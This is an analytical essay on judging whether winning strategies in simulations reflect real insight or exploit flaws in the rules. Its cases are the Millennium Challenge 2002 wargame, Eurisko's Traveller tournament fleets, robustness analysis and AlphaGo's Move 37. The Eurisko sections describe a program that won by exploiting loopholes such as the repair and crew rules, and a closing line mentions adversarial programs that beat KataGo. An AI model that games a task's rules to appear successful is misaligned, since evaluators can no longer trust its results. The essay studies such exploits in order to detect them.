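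Even a correct log of the ships' positions would not prove that those positions were unrealistic. Blue's mission was to reopen a strait, where ships are near land whatever the software does, and Van Riper named the passage of a second amphibious group through that strait as one of his reasons for attacking that morning. When a reporter suggested to Cash that the exercise was meant to test fighting in crowded coastal waters, Cash did not think so, and he blamed known modeling anomalies and the staff's failure to anticipate the attack. It remains unclear whether a real admiral would have brought the carrier and the amphibious ships so close before dealing with the missile batteries on shore.

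The control group had also arranged the start. It skipped the 17 days between a preparatory session and the first day of play, and let Blue's forces arrive during the gap without interference. This artifact hurt Red by keeping it from laying mines and firing missiles from unidentified merchant ships, as it had planned. It also helped Red by putting a carrier group and an amphibious group inside the Gulf, within Red's reach, before any fighting began.

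The last part of the case is that Red knew the exercise timetable. Kernan said that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things", but he was answering a question about chemical weapons and the landing, not the strike on the ships. Earlier in the briefing, he had said that Van Riper was not privy to some of the scheduling because he was concentrating on Red's side. Naval Gazing argues that the strike almost certainly took advantage of the artificial starting conditions, but cites no document to support this.

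Van Riper's reasons for attacking when he did are ones a real commander could have had. Washington had announced a policy of pre-emptive war, Blue had massed ships in the Gulf, two attempts to open talks had failed, and the ultimatum ran out at 10 a.m. Eastern time on July 27. He also writes that technicians had removed his computer's links to the control group and to Blue's data, which answers the charge that he peeked at the schedule. The schedule may still have helped him, because on Zenko's account Blue issued its ultimatum in order to reach the landing that the exercise required. Red may thus have received the troops' timetable in the form of a diplomatic deadline. A real Blue, with no transport aircraft to return, could have kept its enemy unsure of the timing.

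The exercise may have constrained the timing of part of the attack even more tightly. Because the simulation was linked to real-world systems, Red could launch ballistic missiles only during set windows and had to give notice first. One window opened at 11:00, and Blue's defenses began destroying Red ballistic missiles at 11:01 Greenwich time that day. If both times use the same clock, Red was firing when the equipment allowed it, and Blue's operators may have known when to look.

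Two popular accusations have much weaker support. According to Naval Gazing, the naval analyst Stuart Slade claims that Red's small boats would have sunk under the weight of their missiles and that Van Riper more or less made up the forces he used. The blog's author gives no evidence for this and considers it slightly less plausible than the alternatives. In the comments under the article, he also mentions the accusation that Red's motorcycle couriers traveled at the speed of radio, but he attributes it only to "some sources" and says he doesn't know whether it is true.

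Neither accusation would explain the loss of the fleet even if it were correct. Zenko writes that the missiles came from land, commercial ships and aircraft, and Van Riper judged that the small boats had minimal effect. Red used couriers for sensitive messages and apparently kept its radios for urgent ones, so a courier's speed would have mattered less than it does in the story. An evaluator could easily test both claims by deleting every hit from a small boat and adding a realistic delay to every courier's message.

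### Removing the air-launched missiles

After the strike, an expert went through the damage ship by ship. Van Riper describes him as a retired Navy officer with 30 years in surface warfare who had commanded a training group that taught sailors damage control and firefighting. Someone then found that, because of a problem in the way the simulation's programs worked together, one type of Blue defensive missile could not shoot down missiles that Red had launched from aircraft.

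Faults like this arise easily when dozens of programs simulate the same battle. Each program has to recognize the objects the others create, usually from a numerical code for the object's type. If a ship's defense program doesn't treat the code for an air-launched missile as a target, it won't fire at the missile. The developers of the combined simulation knew about this risk. In *Reflections on Building the Joint Experimental Federation*, Ceranowicz, Torpey and colleagues mention that one of them wrote tools to test the codes and another wrote tools to test detonations.

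The expert corrected for the fault by removing every hit from an air-launched missile and reassessing the damage. This took only one ship, the cruiser Antietam, off the list of losses.

The correction more than made up for the flaw it addressed, because it in effect gave Blue a perfect defense against air-launched missiles that used no interceptors or attention. Real ships would have missed some of those missiles, and stopping the rest would have used interceptors and attention that could have gone toward missiles launched from the surface. Red's win plainly did not depend on this flaw.

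The control group ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and it returned several ships that the expert had judged out of action to full operation. The released copy of Van Riper's report has no legible total for the expert's count. If the press figure of 19 is right, the correction reduces the losses to 18, which is 14 more than the control group counted.

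Van Riper says the control group looked for the fewest changes that would let Blue continue. Jones instead reports that an adjudicator decided the attack "wouldn't have happened" in real warfare. Both reasons can be true, but only the second is a judgment about war, and neither man describes any calculation behind that judgment. The figure of four therefore can't be used as an estimate of what the strike would have done in a real war. Refloating the ships was a reasonable way to save the landing, and the control group could have done it while leaving the computed losses on the record.

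### What the correction left untested

The expert left the hits from surface-launched missiles unchanged. If the staff did switch off the ships' defenses, those missiles met little or no resistance. Van Riper doesn't mention the shutdown. He describes a limitation that nobody had recognized, whereas Kernan described something the staff did on purpose, so these were probably two separate faults.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much the difference could matter. Suppose Red aims five missiles at each of 19 ships, a single hit puts a ship out of action, and the defenses stop each missile independently with probability d. A ship escapes only if the defenses stop all five missiles, which has probability d⁵, so the expected loss is 19 × (1 − d⁵) ships. If one of the five missiles aimed at each ship comes from an aircraft, removing the air-launched missiles changes the expected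 loss to 19 × (1 − d⁴).

| Share of missiles stopped | Ships lost, five missiles each | Ships lost, four missiles each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| 80% | 12.8 | 11.2 |
| 90% | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 95% | 4.3 | 3.5 |

In this example, removing the air-launched missiles saves fewer than two ships, however good the defenses are. Improving the defenses from stopping no missiles to stopping 95 percent saves about 15. A correction that spares one cruiser is therefore consistent with very different accounts of the rest of the battle. The defenses would have to stop about 95 percent of the missiles to reduce the losses to the control group's four.

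Suppose an evaluator assigns a 50 percent chance to insight, 10 percent to an exploit of the air-launched fault and 40 percent to some other exploit. The correction removes the 10 percent. The chance of insight rises only to 50/90, or about 56 percent, because a win that depended on the ships' position or the switched-off defenses would have passed the same test.

A better test would have replayed the strike in four versions, with the ships either where they were or at the distance the Navy preferred, and the defenses either off or on. Correcting only one flaw at a time could mislead. If the ships were so close that working defenses had no time to react, and if switched-off defenses would have doomed them at any distance, then either flaw alone was enough to sink the fleet. The strike would still succeed after either correction, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that neither flaw mattered.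 Only the version with both corrections would show that the win depended on them.

The defenses would have needed repair before anyone turned them back on, or the ships would have shot at airliners again. The evaluator would also have needed to let Red search for the fleet and plan again. Otherwise Red's missiles would have flown to the same points as before while the ships were somewhere else, and the strike would have failed for a trivial reason. Finding the fleet over the horizon might then have become the critical step, and Red would have needed scouts or sensors that it had not needed in July.

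To test how much the timing of Red's strike mattered, the exercise could have let Blue wait outside the strait or attack without announcing a deadline, as a real fleet can. If the strike still worked on most days, the timetable was not essential. Setting the defenses to the correct strength would still require evidence from weapon trials or real fighting, such as the 2026 war with Iran.

The strike took place in the computers, so a small team could have repeated it in the autumn without the paratroopers. Kernan said that the advantage of simulation was that the staff could stop, reset and repeat a run until they had the data they needed, and that he would prefer to do more experiments that way. Live troops made it impossible to stop and reset in July.

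Zenko reports that after its fleet was refloated, Blue applied what it had learned and fended off Red's later attacks. This is not good evidence that a forewarned opponent could repair the weakness, because too much else had changed. Within two days the control group had twice revised the rules for night fighting and had begun to direct Red's forces itself, so nobody can say how much of Blue's recovery came from better tactics.

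### Auditing the wins that everyone expected

Blue's successes contained artifacts of the exercise at least as large as any in Red's strike, even though those successes looked like what a superpower with future weapons should achieve.

In 13 minutes on July 27, Blue's defenses destroyed 12 Red ballistic missiles. Over the exercise, Blue fired 117 ship-based interceptors at such missiles, 68 of one type and 49 of another. Van Riper compared this with the Pentagon's plans. The Pentagon had canceled one suitable missile, and the first 50 of another would not arrive until 2008, a year after the scenario was set. Even if those 50 had arrived a year early, 67 of the interceptors Blue fired would not have existed.

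The correction test is the same as for the Antietam. The evaluator goes through the log in order, cancels every interception after the fiftieth shot and works out what the surviving Red missiles would have hit. A stricter version cancels all 117 shots, because the fleet would have had none of these interceptors in 2007. Van Riper advised drawing no conclusions from Blue's success in missile defense.

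At a review on August 1, Bell cited another Blue success, a special-forces operation against a terrorist group, as a sign that the operational net assessment worked. Van Riper writes that the information actually came directly from a special-operations cell in the control group, and that staff later worked backward to connect it to the assessment's database. At the September briefing, Cash told reporters that the assessment had persuaded the Blue commander to target a few individuals instead of using his conventional forces, and that the commander had stressed this in a review. If this was the same operation, the command was presenting a scripted success to the press as a lesson. A log of where each piece of information came from would have shown whether the assessment had produced it.

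The control group's assumptions nearly gave Blue another advantage. To work out how Blue's attacks affected Red's communications, the group's analysts used a model in which Red, after losing part of its network, switched to mobile and satellite phones that Blue could listen to. Van Riper had designed his system to avoid that, and it took detailed briefings to change the analysts' minds. Without those briefings, Blue would have gained intelligence from calls that Red never made, and the result would have looked normal.

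Some wins are too heavily scripted to be corrected. On August 5, Blue's planners found that they could not assemble enough force to take four islands, so the control group had Red's troops on two of them surrender. Van Riper offered three possible reasons for the shortage: the designers had made Red too strong, the operational net assessment had failed to show Blue where to concentrate, or the simulation had left Red with more troops than it should have had. Each would have required a different fix, but once the surrender was scripted, the exercise could no longer show which one was responsible.

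A year earlier, in an exercise called Unified Vision 2001, the control group had told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles. Blue's commander had never known where they were. Zenko explains that the controllers assumed future sensors would find them. Joint Forces Command then reported to Congress that the exercise had supported its concepts. A Red win that relied on assuming perfect knowledge of Blue's positions would surely have faced more questions.

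### The dispute over "experiment" and "free play"

Before Millennium Challenge began, Kernan had promised a determined opponent and said, "this is free play. The OPFOR [opposing force] has the ability to win here." In September he told reporters that he wished he hadn't used the phrase "free play." He said Van Riper had treated an experiment, which tests a hypothesis, as an exercise, which trains existing forces against known standards. The opposing force could think freely, but the schedule, the training areas and the available aircraft limited what it could do.

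Slate notes that many war games are scripted and fewer are free play. Kernan and Cash also disputed Van Riper's portrayal of Red. Kernan told him that he was playing out of character and that the real opponent would never have done what he did. Cash said the command had built a persona for the rogue general that Van Riper did not share. Van Riper replied, at least about chemical weapons, that the persona he had received plainly included a willingness to use them if Blue invaded.

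Calling the event an experiment helps Kernan less than he suggested. An experiment can count against the hypothesis that rapid decisive operations defeat a capable enemy only if the enemy is able to defeat those operations. The command's analysis plan, which Van Riper quotes, defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept, but not rejecting it. Cash, however, said that he wanted his concepts to fail and worked hard to make them fail.

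The distinction does hold for narrower questions. Kernan said of one forced raid that whether the commander won or lost mattered less than whether his headquarters could gather intelligence, decide and pass on orders very quickly. A scripted enemy can be good enough to test this. The command could therefore learn from the later weeks how quickly a headquarters planned, but not whether its plans would have beaten Van Riper.

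The command conceded much of this in its final report, which the public did not see for about a decade. In passages Zenko quotes, it acknowledged that it had constrained Red until "the end state was scripted", and that the script ensured a Blue victory. It also admitted that the early rule changes had caused confusion and might have given Blue an advantage. It was less forthcoming about the fleet. Jones notes that the report called the loss of the carrier group "moderately unsuccessful".

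Teachers of wargaming have since used the exercise as a "poster child" for bad design, according to *Six Rules for Wargaming*, a War on the Rocks article co-written by a member of the Red team. But most of the scripting came after July 27. When Red attacked the fleet, the exercise director had not yet begun to direct Red's forces, and both commanders were still making their own decisions. Despite its faults, the disputed battle is better evidence of how Blue's staff handled a thinking enemy than the victories that followed it.

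## Changing the rules and playing again

The correction test works only on known flaws. To look for unnoticed ones, an evaluator can use a variation test, which replays the winning strategy under many plausible versions of the rules. If the strategy wins under only one version, the evaluator has a reason to distrust it.

The evaluator first lists the assumptions the win may depend on. These include numbers such as missile ranges, procedures such as who fires first, and conditions such as starting positions and the definition of victory. Each assumption then needs a plausible range, preferably from someone who doesn't know which values favor the winner. A missile that hits 70 percent of the time in the game might really hit anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. The evaluator replays the plan while varying one assumption across its range, plots the margin of victory, and repeats this for each of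 the others. Because flaws can combine, some replays should change several assumptions at once. Ten assumptions with three values each make 59,049 combinations, so the evaluator will usually test only a few hundred chosen at random.

The last step is to run the replays again in a simulator built by other people, who will have made some different assumptions without thinking about them. The strategy must stay the same in every replay. If the winner can design a new one for each set of rules, the replays mostly test the winner's skill at finding strategies rather than the original strategy.

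### Sudden collapses and gradual declines

A win that collapses after a tiny change probably depended on a detail of the rules. Eurisko, the program behind the strange fleets in the 1981 spaceship tournament, found a clear example. In that game, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, which is not how real ships lose crew. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the program, describes ships that needed 99 people and carried 101. The first hit killed one person and left the ship fully manned. With 100 people aboard, the same hit would have killed 90.

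A gradual decline is more typical of a sound idea. Lenat (1982), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, suggested that rules of thumb work because the world is mostly continuous, so an action useful in one situation tends to be useful in similar ones. He called this only a metaphor and noted that some environments change abruptly.

In war, a small change in conditions can sometimes decide whether a plan works. Pearl Harbor was about 40 feet deep, and in early 1941 the US Navy assumed that torpedoes dropped from aircraft needed at least 75 feet of water. The Japanese navy fitted its torpedoes with wooden fins to keep them from plunging into the mud. In a wargame that varied how deep the torpedoes plunged, the attack would have succeeded up to about 40 feet and failed completely beyond that. The failure would have reflected a real physical limit, and the planners would have learned from it which problem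 to solve.

A strategy isn't necessarily sound just because its advantage shrinks gradually as the rules change. If a game mistakenly treats missiles as weightless, adding weight in small steps may reduce the winner's margin gradually, even though the strategy depends on that error. A result that hardly changes may only mean that the evaluator didn't vary the assumption that matters.

### How Eurisko designed its first fleet

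Douglas Lenat, an assistant professor at Stanford University, wrote Eurisko to discover new concepts and rules of thumb in several fields. One of these fields was Trillion Credit Squadron, the fleet-battle version of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on up to 100 ships and made about 50 choices for each ship, such as its armor, engines and weapons. Most battles needed little tactical skill, so the designs largely decided who won.

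Lenat entered 146 game concepts by hand and gave Eurisko an ordinary fleet of 20 large, fairly fast ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that a fleet of about 20 giant ships was best. Eurisko changed the fleet at random, discarded illegal versions and simulated battles between the rest. After each battle it compared the two fleets and proposed general rules that would favor the winner's design, such as "more armor is better". It checked these rules against earlier battles. If several rules still fitted, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The surviving rules guided later changes.

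Over many battles the ships became smaller, slower, more numerous and more heavily armored. Eurisko found that enough armor made a ship immune to energy guns, and it lowered its rating of those guns from 500 to 100 on a scale of 1,000. Some discoveries were accidents. In one battle the only survivor of a terrible fleet was a tiny, agile "lifeboat" that the enemy could not hit. Eurisko added such ships to its design and then looked for a ship that could destroy them, in case an opponent had the same idea.

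The final fleet had 96 ships. According to the listing reproduced in collins355's *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, 75 were armored missile ships built from hollowed-out asteroids. Seven were lifeboats, which together made up about half a percent of the fleet's listed cost.

### Why 96 slow ships beat 20 giants

Lenat describes a typical tournament battle. In the first exchange of fire, the opponent's 20 large ships sank about 15 of Eurisko's ships and lost 5. That left Eurisko with 81 ships against 15. After the second exchange the count was 70 against 11, and after two more it was 46 against 1.

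Players have explained this with Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat from the First World War. Pete, in *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion among Traveller players, argues that the core of the fleet just applied it. Suppose Eurisko has A ships, each sinking a enemy ships per exchange, and the enemy has B ships, each sinking b. If firing is continuous, the losses are

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

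Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB makes the right-hand sides equal, so aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle. The side with the larger of aA² and bB² wins. The number of ships is squared because extra ships add firepower and also spread the enemy's fire over more targets.

In the first exchange, a was 5/96 and b was 15/20, which gives 480 for Eurisko and 300 for the giants. The same rates, applied one exchange at a time, predict the second exchange almost exactly. They predict 56 ships against 4 for the fourth, but Lenat reports 46 against 1. Both sides lost ships faster than the model predicts, perhaps because damage from earlier exchanges had built up.

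The model is accurate enough for a small variation test. Suppose the game exaggerated the damage Eurisko's weapons did. The table shows the predicted result at lower damage levels.

| Damage by Eurisko's ships, compared with the game | Winner | Winner's ships left |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Eurisko | 59 of 96 |
| 80% | Eurisko | 45 of 96 |
| 70% | Eurisko | 31 of 96 |
| 65% | Eurisko | 19 of 96 |
| 60% | Giants | 4 of 20 |
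| 50% | Giants | 9 of 20 |

The winner changes at 62.5 percent. The evaluator should plot the margin, because a record of only wins and losses would show a sudden collapse even though nothing in the model changes suddenly.

Changing the enemy's guns has less effect. Even if every giant sank a ship in every exchange, the giants' side would score only 400 against Eurisko's 480. Eurisko's fleet would win against much better gunnery, but not if its own weapons were much weaker than the rules made them.

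### The rules behind the win

Some of those rules were very generous. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft by someone who ran tournament games, lists problems from the first year and proposes a fix for each. It is useful to an evaluator because it shows what an experienced player thought the winning designs relied on.

| Feature of the winning designs | Rule that helped it | Housman's proposal |
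|---|---|---|
| Masses of missiles | Missiles weigh nothing and never run out | A turret holds ten turns' worth, and extra missiles take up weight |
| No reliance on huge guns | Hits quickly weaken a ship's main gun | Only one weapon hit in 20 affects it |
| Spare weapons that absorb damage | A lone battery loses strength one step at a time | A hit destroys a turret battery outright |
| Ships too small and agile to hit | For some ships, no dice roll is high enough | The highest roll always hits a fighter |
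| Retreating for repairs | Ships recover very quickly during battle | No repairs in tournaments |

Ten turns of ammunition would have been plenty for Eurisko's fleet, since a typical battle lasted five exchanges. The limit would have mattered much more in other games Housman mentions, which ran for more than 400 turns. The rule on lone batteries probably mattered more to Eurisko. Lenat says that most of his ships carried a single laser only to absorb damage. A player quoted by Munn, Clark and colleagues in *HG Starships* suspected that the fleet's feeble extra weapons were really armor, since the defender chose which weapon a hit disabled. Without that protection, each hit would have disabled more missiles, and the table above shows that this kind of loss would have hurt the fleet most.

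The lifeboat was plainly a rule exploit that depended entirely on the repair rule. It decided only the final, against an opponent who had also brought slow, heavily armored ships with few large weapons. Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave a lifeboat in front, withdraw everything else for repairs and start again, as often as he liked. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered. Because the two armored fleets never fought, the tournament didn't show whether Eurisko's main design was better than a similar one.

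The other rounds provide weaker evidence than six straight wins would suggest, because probably only the first match was played to the end. The second opponent resigned without firing, and the later ones gave up during the first or second exchange. Still, the resignations show that experienced players, working from the same rules, expected to lose.

### A new fleet for new rules

The organizers changed the rules for 1982. They banned repairs, which made the lifeboat nearly worthless, and greatly reduced the price of large weapons. Eurisko's new fleet won again. Most of its ships were very fast and had no armor, the opposite of the first fleet. In the final, the opponent resigned because of another specialized ship, which had almost no defense.

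Lenat's second win came with a different fleet from the one he entered in 1981, so it was not a successful variation test of the first strategy. He writes that the rule changes had made many of the best designs illegal or useless. The win shows that Lenat and Eurisko could find a strong fleet under two sets of rules, which we would expect from either a good strategist or a good finder of loopholes.

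Heavy armor was essential to Eurisko's first fleet and absent from its second a year later, so its value depended on the details of the rules. The second fleet still had no large weapons, even though they now cost much less, which is some evidence that the preference for small weapons did not depend on the old price of large ones. But Eurisko began the second search with rules of thumb from the first, so it may have kept some features out of habit. Players have looked for a listing of the 1982 fleet without finding one, so nobody can check.

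Lenat probably knew in advance which rule changes were likely, including the ban on repairs. The surviving copy of Housman's draft comes from Lenat's own computer files and is dated February 4, 1982, five months before the tournament. In a 1984 interview by Johnson, in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, Lenat said that the organizers announced the final rules only a week or so before the event, which makes the second win sound like a faster adaptation than it probably was.

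### Lenat's share, and some folklore

Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40 percent, and wrote that neither could have won alone. He credited the program with all the innovative designs. His own part was to read the results every morning, delete rules he thought wrong and reward those he liked. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that 40 percent is probably too much for Eurisko, because Lenat was promoting his software. It also argues that the program was mainly a tool for tedious calculations.

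For decades, outsiders could not examine Eurisko's source code. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame reports finding it in a public archive in November 2023, after Lenat's death. Another programmer has since reportedly run it with almost no changes, so Eurisko was a real, working program. To divide the credit between Lenat and Eurisko, someone would have to rerun the fleet search without a human editing it each morning.

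Several parts of the story deserve less trust than the 1983 paper:

- Later retellings, some of them in Lenat's own words, describe the first fleet as defenseless boats that sank at the first hit. The paper and the published listing both show heavy armor. Lenat may have mixed up the two years.
- Johnson gives the number of simulated battles as about 10,000. Lenat's record for one of the weapons is dated June 4, 1981, a month before the tournament, and battles took at least two minutes each. A single computer running twelve hours a night would have needed four weeks even if every battle had been that short. The figure is possible, since Lenat sometimes used several computers, but it looks like a rough guess.
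- Players often repeat that the 1982 fleet destroyed its own damaged ships to keep its average agility high. Lenat's paper doesn't mention this. Housman's draft would have let players abandon damaged ships, so the trick is plausible if the organizers adopted that rule.
- The claim that the organizers threatened to end the tournament if Eurisko won a third time comes from Lenat.

The human runner-up matters more than the exact division of credit. Lenat reports that a similar but less extreme fleet took second place in 1981. *Navy Fleet Design and the Lessons of (Science Fiction)* (2025), a post on a wargaming blog, says that a teenager designed this fleet and that it was stronger than the winning fleet in a straight fight, but the blogger calls the comparison of strength a conjecture.

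Sources also disagree about the other tournaments that year. *Note to Self* (2025), on the same blog, says that conventional fleets won the other two, while Housman wrote at the time that "the 'Rocks'" (the armored asteroids) had won tournaments. Housman is the better witness because he was there, though players at later events could have copied Eurisko, which the runner-up had no chance to do.

A similar fleet from a separate designer makes it much less likely that Eurisko exploited a mistake in Lenat's programmed version of the game. A fleet built around such a mistake would have failed on the tabletop, and a person working from the rulebook would have had no reason to build it. The advantage was in the published rules, but that doesn't make it an insight into naval war, because both designers had studied the same rulebook.

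### Would the fleet survive a campaign?

After each match, the organizers restored the winner's fleet to its original condition, so a design could lose half its ships in every battle it won and still start the next one at full strength. The fleet also didn't need to be able to travel after a battle. The rules required a fleet to be able to make an interstellar jump of a certain length, and Eurisko's ships met the requirement with external fuel tanks that they dropped on the way.

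In the discussion that Munn and colleagues collected, one player noticed that no ship could jump again without new tanks. An enemy could shoot off the tanks, withdraw and wait a month for the fleet to run out of fuel. The published listing supports him. By the players' figures, the required jump takes fuel equal to 30 percent of a ship's volume, and the main ships carried only 5 percent inside their hulls. *What is a Safari Ship?*, another players' discussion, proposes a fairer test, in which the surviving ships must jump to the next battle or be left behind.

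The square law gives a rough idea of what that would do. Each main ship would have to be about 46 percent larger to carry the jump fuel internally along with the same equipment. If the price of every ship rose in proportion, the budget would buy about 66 ships instead of 96. Fuel tanks are cheap, so the real number would be somewhere in between. The fleet needs 76 to beat the 20 giants, assuming the giants' price already includes enough fuel. The requirement might therefore have reversed the result, even before counting losses from one battle to the next. Supply ships could bring new tanks instead, but the fleet would have to protect those ships.

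Lenat himself judged that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" and perhaps little of use to real naval designers. He had every reason to claim more, so his judgment is strong evidence that most of the fleet's tricks were rule exploits. It is weaker evidence that the advantage of numbers was one, because that advantage doesn't depend on an oddity such as the crew rule.

Phil Pournelle, a former US Navy commander, used the Eurisko fleet in a 2020 talk to argue for more and smaller missile ships. According to the post on navy fleet design, he argues that a ship's ability to survive hits grows only slowly with its size, while adding missiles is cheap. He based this on the naval tactician Wayne Hughes's equations for missile combat, which have nothing to do with Traveller. The resemblance to Eurisko's fleet is limited, since its small ships won partly through armor that real missile boats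 don't have. The blogger also objects that fighting power alone leaves out how different types of ship support each other. The tournament adds almost no support to Pournelle's case for small ships, which rests on Hughes's equations and on real ships.

### When agreement between models counts

Philosophers of science call this kind of reasoning robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins set it out in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every model of a living population simplifies something, so he proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify different things. If they all lead to a similar result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

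Michael Weisberg, in *Robustness Analysis* (2006), describes the procedure more exactly. A researcher first finds a result that many models share, then finds the structure that produces it in all of them, and finally states that if this structure is present and nothing interferes, the result will follow. His example is a principle that holds in a wide range of predator-prey models: anything that kills both predators and prey, such as a general pesticide, increases the number of prey relative to predators.

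For Eurisko's fleet, the conditional claim might be that if every ship can fire at any enemy ship, and ships stop firing once they are lost, then a fleet's strength grows faster than its number of ships. The models can support this claim, but they don't show whether real fleets meet its conditions. At sea, ships first have to find each other, and a fleet that can't see its enemy gains little from having many launchers.

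The best-known objection comes from Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober's 1993 critique of Levins. If we know that one of the models is true, any result they all share must also be true. But if every model may be false, the shared result may only reflect a shared assumption. Eurisko's program and the tabletop game gave the same result for the lifeboat because both followed the same repair rule.

To put the objection in numbers, suppose one exploit in five relies on a flaw that every available simulator shares. At least a fifth of exploits will then pass every simulator, however many there are. Insights pass at most 100 percent of the time, so passing every simulator has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.2, or 5, in favor of insight. This would raise the 42 percent chance of insight from the earlier naval example to no more than 79 percent, just short of the 80 percent that the navy needed.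 To do better, the evaluator needs evidence from a source that doesn't share the flaw.

### Checking machine-made plans in a second simulator

Planners who use AI face the Eurisko problem on a larger scale. DARPA's Gamebreaker program looked for imbalances in video games and asked teams to find which parameters most affected a game's balance. Finding those parameters is much the same as the first half of a variation test, and it should expose a strategy that works only because one parameter is badly set.

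A later DARPA program, SCEPTER, separates the search from the check. Machines search quickly for new courses of action, and human planners review the results in detailed military simulations that they already trust. The separate check makes sense because a fast simulator has to leave out a lot that the detailed ones include. The most useful figure from such a program would be the share of winning plans that still win in the detailed simulations. A low share would suggest that the search had mostly found artifacts of the fast simulator. A high share would be encouraging only if the two simulators used different sources for important numbers, such as how often a missile hits.

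Robotics researchers use the same method and can compare the result with reality much more easily. In *Humanoid-Gym*, Gu, Wang and Chen (2024) trained walking programs for humanoid robots in one physics simulator, tested them in another and then ran them on real robots. They adjusted the second simulator to match the real robot's movements more closely, so it contained information that the first simulator lacked.

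A military evaluator can do something similar by using data from live firings to set missile performance in the second simulator. If a plan wins in one simulator and loses in the other, the evaluator can copy assumptions from one to the other, one at a time, until the results match. The evaluator can then run a trial to test the assumption that changed the result.

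## Checking new moves in Go and chess

Nobody needs a weapons trial to check a move in Go or chess, because the rules are the whole subject. Whether a move is sound has an exact answer, at least in principle. Score a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1 for the player whose turn it is. The value V of a position under best play is then

V(position) = the largest value of −V(next position) over all legal moves

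The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for one player is bad for the other. A move is sound if it achieves this largest value. Finding V means following every line of play to the end of the game. Nobody can do that on a full-sized Go board, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, according to DeepMind's chief executive (Hassabis, 2026, *From games to biology and beyond*). Evaluators instead let a program search deeper, check which moves other programs choose, and watch whether other players can learn the idea and win with it.

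### Move 37

In the second game of the match in Seoul in March 2016, Lee Sedol had a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, in a fairly open part of the board. AlphaGo, playing Black, put a stone diagonally next to it on the fifth line. Go players call this a shoulder hit. They normally use it against a stone on the third line, to press it down toward the edge, where it can surround little territory. Conventional advice was that a shoulder hit against a stone on the fourth line gave the opponent too much territory along the side in return for vague influence over the center.

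Some observers thought the move must be a glitch, according to Quartz's *It's not a human move*. In the LessWrong discussion *what was so great about move 37*, a participant describes commentators first calling it a "misclick", then saying "this is known to be bad", and finally accepting it. Fan Hui, a European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, found the move odd at first and then beautiful. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose.

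The move evidently surprised people, but these reactions are poor evidence that it was sound. People who changed their minds while watching AlphaGo win were partly reacting to the win. Experts can also draw the wrong conclusion from their own surprise. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue so astonished Garry Kasparov in one 1997 game that he accused its programmers of cheating and maintained the charge for nearly 20 years, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

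The best-known number about Move 37 measures only how unusual the move was. AlphaGo had learned to predict human moves from records of expert games, and DeepMind's engineers found that it estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose this one. It played the move anyway because its search rated the resulting positions highly. A low probability doesn't show that a move is good, since most moves that experts almost never play are bad. Google gave the same figure for Lee's Move 78 in the fourth game, which he won.

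Hassabis calls Move 37 decisive because about 100 moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because AlphaGo won four of the five games and might well have won this one with an ordinary move, and a stone near the middle of the board often turns out to be useful. Showing that the move was decisive would require comparing it with the best alternative from the same position.

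### What stronger programs say

An evaluator can make that comparison by giving a stronger program the position just before the move, without revealing what was played, and recording the move it selects. The program then estimates the chance of winning after the surprising move and after the move it selected. If the gap between the two estimates shrinks as the search gets longer, the surprising move was probably better than it first looked.

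The program can also play both versions to the end against itself many times, but detecting small differences takes many games. If each side wins about half the games, the difference between two win rates, each measured over n games, has a standard error of √(0.5/n). For a gap of two percentage points to equal two standard errors, the program has to play about 5,000 games with each move.

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports an analysis by KataGo, a free program that trains by self-play. KataGo would have made another exchange (a move and the opponent's reply) first and then played the same shoulder hit. This supports AlphaGo's idea, though perhaps not its timing. The board had more than 300 empty points, so the two programs are very unlikely to have agreed by luck.

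KataGo's evaluation is more reliable than the commentators' because the best programs are now much stronger than people. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports an Elo rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught successor to AlphaGo, and says that no human has passed 3,900. In the Elo system, a player who is d points weaker has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)). Taken literally, the formula gives a player rated 3,900 about one win in 1,600 games against AlphaGo Zero.

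The gap between top human players and Go programs seems smaller move by move than their results suggest, because slightly better moves, repeated over a whole game, can produce very lopsided results. Lantz reports in *go lives* that the top human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, which is worth roughly one extra move. Strong human players are therefore not wrong about most moves, and an evaluator shouldn't assume that every time a program departs from human practice, it has found a deep idea.

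A program can beat everyone and still play imperfectly. In her thesis, *Analysing KataGo*, Husna (2024) recounts how researchers who solved the board game Awari compared its two top programs, which people had thought almost perfect, with a database of correct play. The programs chose a correct move in only 82 and 87 percent of cases. Husna also tested KataGo on Go endgames with known solutions and found that it had trouble matching an exact solver. Attackers have also built programs that beat KataGo by exploiting specific weaknesses.

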